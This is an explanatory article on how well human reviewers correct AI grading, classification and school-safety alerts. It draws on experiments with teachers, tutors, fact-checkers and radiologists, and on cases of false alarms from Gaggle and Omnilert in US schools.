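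The researchers sensibly asked for the mark before the ratings so that the ratings couldn't influence it, but the mark may also have influenced the ratings. A teacher who had just let a 5 stand had a reason to think well of whoever proposed it, while one who had just overturned it had a reason not to. Goulas and colleagues call their evidence on this point suggestive, and propose experiments that would vary the grader's track record directly.

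Goulas and colleagues recommend designing grading tools to signal competence and accountability, so that teachers examine the tools' advice as critically as they would a colleague's. But if their explanation is right, making a tool look more competent would lead teachers to leave more of its harsh marks unchanged.

The study does show that teachers' opinions of AI are a poor guide to what they will do with its marks. On the scale from −5 to 5, the teachers averaged −1.03 on whether they would be willing to let AI grade and −1.33 on whether it would be ethically acceptable. Megalokonomou told Dolan that they rated the AI "less fair, less competent, and less accountable" than a colleague, and that distrust did not make them more vigilant. They relied on AI more than on humans for harsh marks but trusted it less, which contradicts Monash University's headline that people trust AI more than humans.

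### One script and no pupil

Each teacher marked one script by a fictional pupil, in a survey that took about seven minutes, and the mark didn't affect anyone's term report. A teacher in a school would mark thirty scripts with the same software, and might learn where it goes wrong, or might be tired by the twentieth and stop checking. She would also usually know the pupils. Goulas and colleagues concede that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could push teachers towards either the AI's mark or their own judgment.

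All the teachers worked in Greece. Their average age was 49, compared with 40 for Greek teachers in general, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of the profession. The planted error always moved a score of 5 by three points. A one-point error may be easier to overlook, and near a pass mark it could do more harm.

Real reviewers might also ignore the proposed mark at first. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who were supposed to oversee an AI's grading mostly started by grading every test by hand, then compared their marks with the AI's. This should reduce the AI's influence on their marks, but it uses up the time the AI was meant to save. Some participants looked especially for tests where the AI had awarded too few points and the student would fail. Those are the harsh errors that Greek teachers were slower to correct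 when they came from an AI.

### Overruling an AI that is right

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 volunteers from the research recruitment site Prolific to judge whether a tutor's reply to a pupil was effective praise. The study's training module defined effective praise as specific and crediting the pupil's effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. In most rounds, participants saw a verdict from GPT-4, sometimes with written reasons or highlighted phrases. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on 16 of every 20 replies.

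The tutors got 69.6% of their judgments right without AI and 70.3% when they could see the AI's verdict. The other participants went from 71.4% to 74.2%. With both reasons and highlighting, the tutors reached 72.9% and the others 76.8%. Across all rounds, people did better with the AI than without it, but neither group's average in any condition reached the 80% that the AI would have scored unchecked.

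Chen and colleagues conclude that the tutors did worse than they could have because they overrode correct advice. The table below rearranges their figures for the rounds without AI and the rounds in which the AI gave only a verdict. Each reply was either effective or not, so a tutor who misjudged a reply that the AI also misjudged gave the same answer as the AI.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Others, no AI | Others, AI verdict |
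|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI when the AI is right | 74.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 86.6% |
| Same answer as the AI when the AI is wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Difference | 23.3 points | 13.4 points | 24.1 points | 11.1 points |

The tutors rejected correct AI verdicts about 21% of the time, compared with about 13% for the others, so the tutors underrelied on the AI more. But in the same twenty replies, they also overrelied on it, accepting two thirds of the incorrect verdicts.

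The replies the AI misjudged were hard for people too. The tutors got 52% of the same kinds of reply wrong when they had no advice, so the AI's verdict can be blamed only for the rise from 52% to 66%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with logic problems, uses a cleaner design in which people answer both before and after they see the advice. The advice has misled someone if she starts with the right answer and switches after seeing wrong advice, but not if she was wrong from the start.

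A useful reviewer agrees with the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Tutors who worked alone, without seeing the AI's answers, agreed with it 23 percentage points more often when it was right. When they could see its answers, the difference fell to 13 points, and for the other participants it fell from 24 to 11. Seeing the answers made people more likely to agree with them whether they were right or wrong, and accuracy rose a little only because the AI was right four times in five.

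The same figures give a rough idea of how good the AI had to be. For the tutors, seeing its verdicts gained 3.6 percentage points of accuracy on the replies it got right and lost 2.9 on the ones it got wrong. If people went on following right and wrong verdicts at the same rates, an AI that was right less than about 76% of the time would have made the tutors worse than they were alone. For the other participants, who followed it more, the break-even point is about 71%. (In practice the rates would probably shift as people noticed a bad adviser.)

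Written explanations made people less likely to reject a correct AI verdict but more likely to accept a wrong one, and did not significantly improve accuracy. Highlighting had no significant effect on either error. Both kinds of explanation slowed people down, from about seven seconds per reply without AI to ten to twelve with an explanation.

These "experienced" tutors had an average age of 22 and, on their own, were no more accurate than people recruited online, so they are a poor stand-in for teachers with twenty years' experience. Two senior tutors decided the correct answers, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements, so some of the overrides may have been reasonable differences of opinion about praise. Even so, a person who is right 70% of the time will usually make less accurate decisions by overruling an adviser who is right 80% of the time, unless she can tell which of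 the adviser's verdicts are wrong.

Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, report what looks like a more extreme case. Health professors sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking each one required, with help from a ChatGPT classifier that had been right on 95 of 100 test questions. When the professors kept an answer that differed from the classifier's, their median accuracy was only 29.4%. Lopes and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Only four professors took part, and the published breakdown covers two of them, with 17 of these disagreements for one and 3 for the other.

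Even a fairly careful reviewer would look bad by that measure. Suppose the AI gets 5 questions in 100 wrong, and she catches 4 of them but also objects to 10 of the 95 right answers. Only 4 of her 14 objections, or 29%, are correct. Her objections have the same base-rate problem as a chat filter's flags, but her review still lowers the number of right answers from 95 to 89.

### Disputes without an answer key

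A teacher who reviews a flag rarely has an answer key. She has a pupil's account and perhaps a colleague's, and has to decide whom to believe. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied similar judgments in commerce. Fifty people in China each said which side they supported in 70 disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a review platform similar to Yelp. Half of them also saw suggestions presented as an AI's, which the researchers had put together from the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's volunteer reviewers.

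The researchers added a small cue to many of the disputes that proved nothing about who was right. It was an appeal to "the platform's rule", a threat, an offer of compensation, technical vocabulary or padding. Without AI, all five cues made people favour the business more. In several cases, this happened whichever side used the cue. People saw a business that offered compensation as sincere, but a customer who asked for a discount as opportunistic.

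The suggestions weakened four of the five tilts, those from threats, compensation, technical vocabulary and padding. Participants said the listed reasons drew their attention back to what the dispute was about. But the tilt from citing rules grew, with support for the business 8.3 percentage points higher than in the group without AI. There was also a new tilt towards the side whose statement contained a web link, even though the link led nowhere. One participant thought the link more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", but nobody had verified it. According to Li and colleagues, such participants treated the suggestion as a "completed verification", which gave them less reason to check for themselves.

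The participants skipped a piece of work because they wrongly assumed the AI had done it, which is a different failure from following a wrong verdict. A teacher could easily make the same mistake with an alert, assuming the software had checked the assignment or the rest of the conversation when it had only scored one message.

The study doesn't show how often people were right, because it measured shifts in support and had no independent standard for who deserved it. The researchers also made many comparisons with few participants. They report the same test statistic for three comparisons, and in two of them it doesn't match the effect size beside it, which looks like a copying error. Li and colleagues suggest that people who judge disputes in education may likewise lean towards the teacher because of her standing, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

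### Deferring too much and too little

Chen's tutors accepted some of the AI's wrong verdicts and rejected some of its right ones, so they couldn't be sorted into gullible teachers who need a warning and stubborn ones who need encouragement. A general warning about AI would probably have made them reject more verdicts of both kinds without making them better at telling right from wrong. A school makes the same tradeoff when it moves the threshold on a filter.

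Three differences between the studies might explain when people defer too much and when too little.

The evidence is strongest for the direction of the error, because Goulas and colleagues assigned it at random and changed little else, though this was a single experiment with one script per teacher. The study of tutors fits the pattern loosely. Three of the four wrong verdicts in each set of twenty rejected praise that was fine, so most of the bad advice that people followed was too strict. But the study had no human adviser for comparison, and its published results don't separate strict errors from generous ones, so it is conjecture that strictness affected whether people followed the advice.

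The evidence on expertise is mixed. The trained tutors followed the AI less than untrained people did, but in Greece the more highly educated teachers seemed, if anything, to follow its harsh marks more. Training in a task could make people trust their own answers more, while confidence with technology could make them trust the machine's. No experiment here measured both in the same people. The tutors were also no more accurate than anyone else, so their results may reflect confidence more than skill.

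Making a mistake easy to see is evidently not enough to get it corrected. The Greek teachers had an error that anyone could find by counting to five, and a good part of it went uncorrected. Reviewers surely often catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, but how much visibility helps remains unknown, because neither Goulas and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues showed people the same error in both an obvious and an obscure form.

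None of these people was reviewing a flag on a pupil's message or a score from an AI-writing detector. If the finding about harsh marks carries over, it is bad for the pupil with the monster story, because a false alarm, like a harsh mark, rates her worse than she deserves. But it may not carry over, because a teacher worn down by false alarms has seen the software fail in a way that the Greek teachers never did.

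Goulas and Megalokonomou have registered further trials. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit 1,500 teachers and have them mark short pieces of work with no suggestion, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade plus some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI grades would be wrong. The first experiment had no group that marked without a suggestion, so this trial could show how much of the remaining error comes from the suggestion itself. It could also show whether a reason helps teachers tell good grades from bad or, as with the tutors, only makes them agree with the AI more.

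Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give 3,000 teachers real handwritten scripts under different pupils' names. A third would mark alone, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant built to be either consistently fair or consistently harsh. This would test whether teachers defer to a harsh assistant that they can use, whereas the first experiment had only a label. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, add marks of varying strictness to a trial of an AI training course for teachers. The trial of explanations was due to end in January 2026 and the trial with pupils' names in July 2026. Both dates have passed, but the registry entries list no results.

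## Arranging review so that it corrects errors

Trained tutors who could see GPT-4's verdict when judging praise did slightly better than tutors working alone, but worse than GPT-4 alone. This is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

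A school that already has a filter or a grading program wants to know whether adding a reviewer will make its decisions more accurate. In these experiments, that depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better on their own. When people were better, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone.

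In one study pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people worked with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy by themselves and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy by themselves and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, a school should assign reviewers to the tasks they do better than the machine. A teacher can probably tell a horror story from a threat better than a filter can, but she may not improve the accuracy of a program that marks multiplication.

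When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a teacher does with a flag or a grade, the human-AI combination scored 0.27 below the better performer. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. That gain was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly better than the result for choices. Showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference.

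In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is what schools usually mean by human review. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few for a firm conclusion.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, add evidence on dividing the work. They repeated the earlier analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which it had included. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better performer, by 0.35. Experiments that divided the work had better results on both comparisons. Those that showed explanations had larger gains over people alone, unlike in the earlier analysis.

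The finding about divided labour is tentative, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. In addition, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. But experiments that directly test particular arrangements also support the finding.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If a teacher sees a program's proposed mark of 5 out of 10 before she reads the work, that number acts as an anchor and shifts her own estimate towards it. If she writes down her mark first, the program's mark can't influence it, and she can look again wherever the two differ.

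Some British universities and colleges have been trying out AI marking with the education technology body Jisc, on the condition that a person oversees it. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports a concern from the pilot that oversight could shrink to skimming the work and the AI's feedback "before clicking 'next'". Drawing on the pilot, Jisc suggests that academics read the work and make notes before they see any AI feedback, so that they are better placed to criticise it. This is sensible, but Times Higher Education reports no comparison between academics who did this and academics who didn't.

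In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made such a comparison with food. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but it identified the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others used one of three versions meant to make them think first. They had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

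| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% on questions where the AI was right, which offset most of the gain on questions where it was wrong. People apparently followed the AI less in general, without becoming much better at telling good advice from bad.

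None of the three versions did significantly better than the others, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer writing down an answer over waiting. A 30-second wait would be easier to add to a grading program, though teachers might well spend it on something other than grading.

People who were made to think first also found the system more complex, rating its complexity 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They trusted and liked it slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across participants, the more someone trusted and liked the system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A school that chooses a grading tool by asking staff which one they enjoyed using might therefore choose the one whose mistakes they are least likely to catch.

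The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those who enjoy it improved significantly on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement. Their share of correct answers rose from 2% to 11%.

### Dividing cases between the machine and a person

Another way to avoid anchoring reviewers is to let the software decide some cases and give the rest to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with fact-checking. Participants in the United States judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They had a link to a Google search and earned a bonus for each correct answer. GPT-4o, working without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities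 so that about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

They first measured how often people were right at each probability they saw. Call the AI's probability *x* and people's accuracy at that probability *V*(*x*). If the AI decides by itself, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). A person should therefore get the case only when

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

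At *x* = 0.5 the AI's prediction is no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time, a gain of 12 percentage points. But below 0.33 and above 0.69, people did worse than they would have by following the AI. They gave its predictions too little weight. They also made less effort when it was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 0.5.

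Agarwal and colleagues attribute the first problem mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment, and only slightly to distrust of the AI. Twenty-nine percent of the statements that people called certainly false were true. The drop in effort mattered much less for accuracy.

In a second round with new participants, the researchers compared several ways of organising the work. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

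| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Having a person decide every case with the AI's help, which is how most schools picture human review, was slightly less accurate than letting the AI decide alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest was more accurate than either approach, and it took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Showing people the AI's probability on their share of the cases made no detectable difference. Reviewers in this arrangement could judge the uncertain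 cases without seeing the AI's answer, with almost no loss of accuracy.

An invented example shows why dividing the work can help a teacher. Software marks 100 short answers as right or wrong, and the teacher has 40 minutes to check them. The software is confident about 80 answers and marks 76 of them correctly. It is unsure about the other 20 and marks 12 correctly, so 88 of the 100 marks would be correct without review.

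She could spend 24 seconds on each of the 100 answers. If at that speed she fixes 3 of the 12 wrong marks and spoils 2 of the 88 correct ones, 89 marks will be correct. Or she could use the same 40 minutes to spend two minutes on each of the 20 uncertain answers and leave the other 80 alone. If she marks 18 of the 20 correctly, 94 marks will be correct, because 76 of the other 80 already were.

The example assumes that the software is wrong more often when its confidence is low. If its confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, the 20 answers it sent her would be no harder than the others. About 70 of the 80 answers she didn't read would have correct marks, and the 18 she marked correctly would bring the total to about 88. Her 40 minutes of work would have improved almost nothing, and glancing at every answer would have been slightly better. Even when low confidence does predict errors,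 the four wrong marks the software gave with high confidence stay wrong, because nobody reads those answers.

A school can't easily check this assumption. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o against a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers, and a school has no comparable database for its pupils' messages. A vendor might have one, but the pupils whose messages it contains may write differently from the school's.

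The rule for dividing cases also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for judging whether statements are true but not for finding threats. If 10 messages in 50,000 are real concerns, a filter that called everything harmless would be right 99.98% of the time, and a rule that maximised accuracy might never send anything to a teacher. A school would do better to weigh the time spent reading a message against the harm of missing a threat. If missing one is a thousand times as bad as wasting two minutes of a teacher's time, and she would recognise a real threat when she read it, she should read any message with more than a one in a thousand chance of being real, though few schools have enough staff to read that many.

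The best division of work between people and AI also changes as the software improves. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access, replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements that should go to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. The best division would get 86.7% of statements right, barely more than the 86.4% the AI would get right alone. If people still made every decision with the AI's probability in front of them, accuracy would be only 83.0%. The researchers had no new participants and assumed that people would respond to the better model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

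### What the reviewer knows that the machine doesn't

Fact-checkers with a search engine know little that a good AI with internet access couldn't find out, but a teacher may know much more than the software about the pupil and the assignment. The best evidence on the value of knowledge that the AI lacks comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used.

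The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions didn't on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions helped when it was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. (Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

The radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and also treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. A teacher could make the second mistake with the monster story. She notices the word "blood", sees that the filter has flagged the story for violence, and thinks she has two separate signs of trouble. If the filter flagged the story because of that word, she has counted the same evidence twice.

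Given these errors, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. This agrees with the fact-checking experiment, although the fact-checkers overrated their own judgment, whereas the radiologists mainly underrated the AI. The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. This is only a hypothesis, and the Greek teachers, though professionals, deferred too much to the AI when it was harsh.

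The result about clinical history is more useful for schools. An alert that includes the assignment and the rest of the conversation gives the teacher information the filter may not have used, while a score and a highlighted word mostly repeat what the filter has already taken into account. Nobody has yet run the radiology experiment with teachers and flags, but if its results also hold for them, vendors should put more effort into showing context than into explaining scores.

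### Letting people set the rules

A model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar material. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a model to spot toxic comments on Wikipedia and then ran it on comments from Reddit. Of the Reddit comments it scored above 0.93, only 58% were toxic. Sending only the uncertain cases to a person would have left those confident mistakes in place.

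Their alternative is to have people work out beforehand where they can trust the model. A moderator searches for a word, reads some of the comments that contain it, and checks how the model classified them. If the model does well, she adds the word to a list. Once the system is running, the model can act only on comments that it classifies as toxic and that contain a word on the list. The moderator thus judges a class of cases once instead of reviewing each one.

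A word doesn't have to be rude to make a useful rule. On Wikipedia, "you" worked as a rule because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. A keyword filter that reported every comment containing "you" would be useless.

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 online workers, few of whom knew much about moderation, and had each write at least ten rules. A quarter of them wrote keyword rules, which report every comment containing a word, without any model. The others wrote rules for when to trust the model. Those rules gave higher precision than the model alone on both Wikipedia and Reddit. They also beat the keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was weak. A school might therefore do just as well with a plain word list if its filter was trained on very different material.

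Explanations didn't improve the rules. Some workers saw a list of the words the model relied on most, which helped them write rules faster but made their rules slightly worse on Reddit. They tended to copy words from the list, including a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly.

In a school, a teacher might let the filter block slurs by itself but require it to send her anything violent that a pupil writes in a creative-writing assignment. She could test such a rule on last term's messages before using it. In the experiment, the system ignored messages that no rule covered, and Lai and colleagues gave little weight to recall because volunteer moderators can't deal with every toxic comment. A school can't ignore a threat just because it is worded unexpectedly, so it would have to send the messages that no rule covers to a person or another model. The researchers also propose the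 method for large numbers of low-stakes decisions, so it is better suited to blocking a swear word than to deciding whether to phone a pupil's parents.

### The time that careful review takes

One objection is that careful review uses up the time that automation was supposed to save. A teacher who reads each essay and settles on a mark before looking at the program's mark has already done most of the marking. The same objection appears in the findings from the Jisc pilot: if the reviewer puts in that much effort, "then what is the purpose of using AI at all?" On this view, the academic who clicks "next" has a reason other than laziness. Her university gave her the tool to reduce her workload, and it can do that only if she trusts some of its output without checking.

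Those involved in the pilot judged that AI marking with human oversight may not save any time, though Times Higher Education gives no figures for marking time or accuracy. Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI, argues that the benefit is richer and faster feedback for the same effort. He would have the academic judge the overall quality of the work and its standout features, while the AI checks it against the criteria and writes up the comments. This divides the work within each essay, whereas the fact-checking experiment divided it between cases. It fits Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier finding that combinations of humans and AI do better at creating things than at choosing between options.

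The fact-checking experiment cut the time per statement from 45 seconds to 20 and raised accuracy. It saved time by leaving more than half the statements to the AI, without human review. A school that has told parents that a person checks every result can't save time this way without breaking or changing that promise.

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026) describes giving up some of the time that automated grading could have saved him. He had come back from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments, which would have taken 15 hours at two minutes each. He built a tool that could grade work against his rubric and return the grade and comments to the student without his seeing them. Then a student told him how motivating an encouraging comment had been, and Swanson realised that he had neither written nor read it. The comment was accurate, but he removed the automatic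 return in April 2026. The AI now drafts every grade and comment, and he checks each one before it goes out.

Swanson did this because he thinks that when students receive a teacher's judgment, a teacher should have made it. That is a good reason whether or not his checks make the grades more accurate, and he reports no figures on whether they do. His new dashboard has a person review every grade, but it shows him the AI's draft before he has formed a view, so the draft can still anchor his judgment. He says that review has to mean checking the work against the rubric, not glancing at a score and clicking approve, but the dashboard allows both.

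A few times the tool took off points for work it had missed, usually because part of the page was missing from the screenshot or the writing was very faint. The students noticed because they knew what they had written, and when they complained, he checked their work and restored the points. Sending him only the uncertain grades might not have caught these mistakes, because the tool may rate a grade as certain even when part of the page is missing.

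## Who has authority after a school safety alert

When Swanson corrects a grade that his tool drafted, the student gets the corrected grade. But a school safety alert may go to several people, and some of them can act on it without asking the others. The third premise of the argument for human review is that the reviewer's decision takes effect. With a safety alert, that depends on who else has the alert and what the law requires them to do. In Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police came in response to a false alarm even though three reviewers had correctly cancelled it within two minutes.

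### Who sees an alert first

Many American schools monitor students' accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. Gaggle scans school email, documents and other material in Google, Microsoft and Canvas accounts, according to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*. GoGuardian Beacon, a rival product, monitors searches, web browsing, Gmail and Outlook, popular AI chat sites and other web apps on school-issued devices, according to GoGuardian.

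Gaggle's own staff check flagged items first. According to *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal analysis of the company's monitoring, they sort the items into three tiers and contact the school immediately about the most serious, "possible student situations". Gaggle says that partway through one school year, its reviewers had sent alerts for less than 3% of flagged items. The district decides what to do about the items reviewers pass on, but the reviewers' decision to dismiss an item stands because the school never hears about it.

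Beacon sends its alerts to school staff on an "escalation list". GoGuardian also offers a 24-hour service in which its specialists check alerts that suggest a pupil is actively planning suicide, then phone people on the list. If nobody answers, the alert gets a red "Failed to Contact" badge. The third premise can fail here too, because a reviewer may rightly decide that a pupil needs help but be unable to reach anyone at the school to provide it.

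Gaggle says it avoids calling the police unless it can't reach the school's emergency contact and a child may be in immediate danger. WHYY reported from the Central Bucks school district in Pennsylvania that a Beacon alert can in some cases go to parents and police as well as school staff. In most cases, then, the district decides, subject to state law, whether an alert leads to a quiet conversation, a call home or a police visit.

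### What followed the alerts in three places

Lurye (2025), in the Associated Press article *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle alerted the Lawrence, Kansas, school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

If Gaggle followed its stated process, its own reviewers had already approved those alerts. If its figure of less than 3% also held in Lawrence, the software would have flagged at least 40,000 items to produce 1,200 alerts. The company's reviewers would have spared the district from reading most of those items, but officials would still have had to dismiss nearly 800 non-issues.

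Dismissing an alert doesn't necessarily undo what the software has done. Gaggle flagged photographs by students in a Lawrence photography class as possible nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. By then the software had deleted the pictures from their Google Drives. Some students had copies on their own devices and could show that it was a false alarm. Without those copies, the principal would have had to judge pictures the software had removed. Gaggle advertises such removal as a way to stop explicit images from spreading. That is a good reason to act quickly, but a school could hide a picture from other students and still keep it for a reviewer.

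Lawrence Public Schools tells families that a worrying word in a story or a research project needs no further investigation. The rule is sensible, but someone has to open the item to apply it. One student, Natasha Torkzaban, told Lurye that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". She and other students have sued the district, alleging that the surveillance is unconstitutional. District officials say they later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

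In Polk County, Florida, a district of over 100,000 students, Gaggle sent the school safety program almost 500 alerts in four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, or about one for every seven alerts. The cases fell under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation for anyone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Futurism later wrote that at least 72 children had been "arrested or hospitalized involuntarily". Lurye, who drew on officers' statements at public school board meetings, mentions no arrests among the 72.

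A Polk County alert is supposed to go through another review before a child is sent to hospital. School officials or police must make a reasonable attempt to reach a mental health professional, who can examine the child remotely. If the professional thinks the child is a danger to herself or others, a hospital can hold her for up to three days, according to Moore, a reporter for the local news site LkldNow. The professional is better qualified to judge than a teacher or a software company's reviewer.

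The number of hospitalisations doesn't show how often those decisions were right. Hospitalisation may have saved the child's life in some of the 72 cases, but in others the child may have needed a counsellor rather than three days on a ward. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. A wrong decision can therefore harm a child even if the hospital sends them home the next morning.

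In the third case, a 13-year-old at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee made a joke while chatting with friends through her school account in August 2023. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle detected the message, and officers arrested her that morning.

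Officers interrogated and strip-searched the student, and she spent the night in a cell, unable to speak to her parents, according to her mother and the parents' lawsuit. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Her mother called the remark wrong and stupid, but said the context showed it was not a threat.

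Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used Gaggle as intended, and that he wished it had treated the remark as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". He may well be right about the school, but his answer also shows how little authority the company has once it sends an alert. Although Gaggle can promise that a person will review every alert, it can't ensure that the school will respond sensibly.

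### Laws that decide in advance

Human reviewers are meant to judge an alert in context. Someone who reads the whole chat can ignore the remark, speak to the girl, phone her mother or call the police. A mandatory-reporting rule removes the option of not involving the police. A zero-tolerance rule goes further by fixing the response whatever the circumstances.

In 2023, Tennessee passed what Lurye calls a zero-tolerance law, which requires schools to immediately tell the police about any threat of mass violence against a school. Someone still has to decide whether a remark is such a threat, and the girl's message didn't mention a school. Lurye doesn't say who contacted the police or whether that person thought the law required it.

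Even where the law leaves some room for judgment, an official has good reason not to use it. If she fails to report a threat that turns out to be real, she has broken the law and children may die, whereas if she reports a joke, the pupil suffers most of the consequences. A cautious official will therefore report anything that could be read as a threat, so her review will change few outcomes.

Reporting a message to the police should require much stronger evidence than reading it. A teacher can reasonably read a message that is very unlikely to be a real threat, but a call to the police can put a child in a cell overnight. A rule that requires immediate reporting narrows that difference in evidence, because it leaves staff little time to read the rest of the chat or talk to the pupil.

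Legislators have a reason to limit discretion. A principal who likes a pupil might persuade herself not to report a real threat, and the police can find out things she can't, such as whether there is a gun at home. But a state could require schools to report threats promptly and still let the police respond with a conversation. In the Tennessee case, the arrest, the search and the night in jail did more harm than a phone call between the school and an officer would have.

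For some alerts, the school's staff can't review the content. When Gaggle finds what appears to be a sexually explicit picture of a child, federal law requires the company to register it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Gaggle tells the district that the image exists but doesn't send it. This avoids passing around an image of abuse, but it also means nobody at the school can point out when a picture is innocent.

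Other alerts never pass through the school. A lawyer in Florida told Lurye about a teenage client who had joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the remark, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her on school grounds within hours. Nobody had consulted her teachers, who might have recognised that she was joking.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

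The Baltimore County case concerns video rather than text, but it is the clearest record of a correct review that had no effect. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had a bag of Doritos and was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

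Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff look at each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, they notify the police. Other staff get the same alerts, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The district gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
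| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school safety liaison from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

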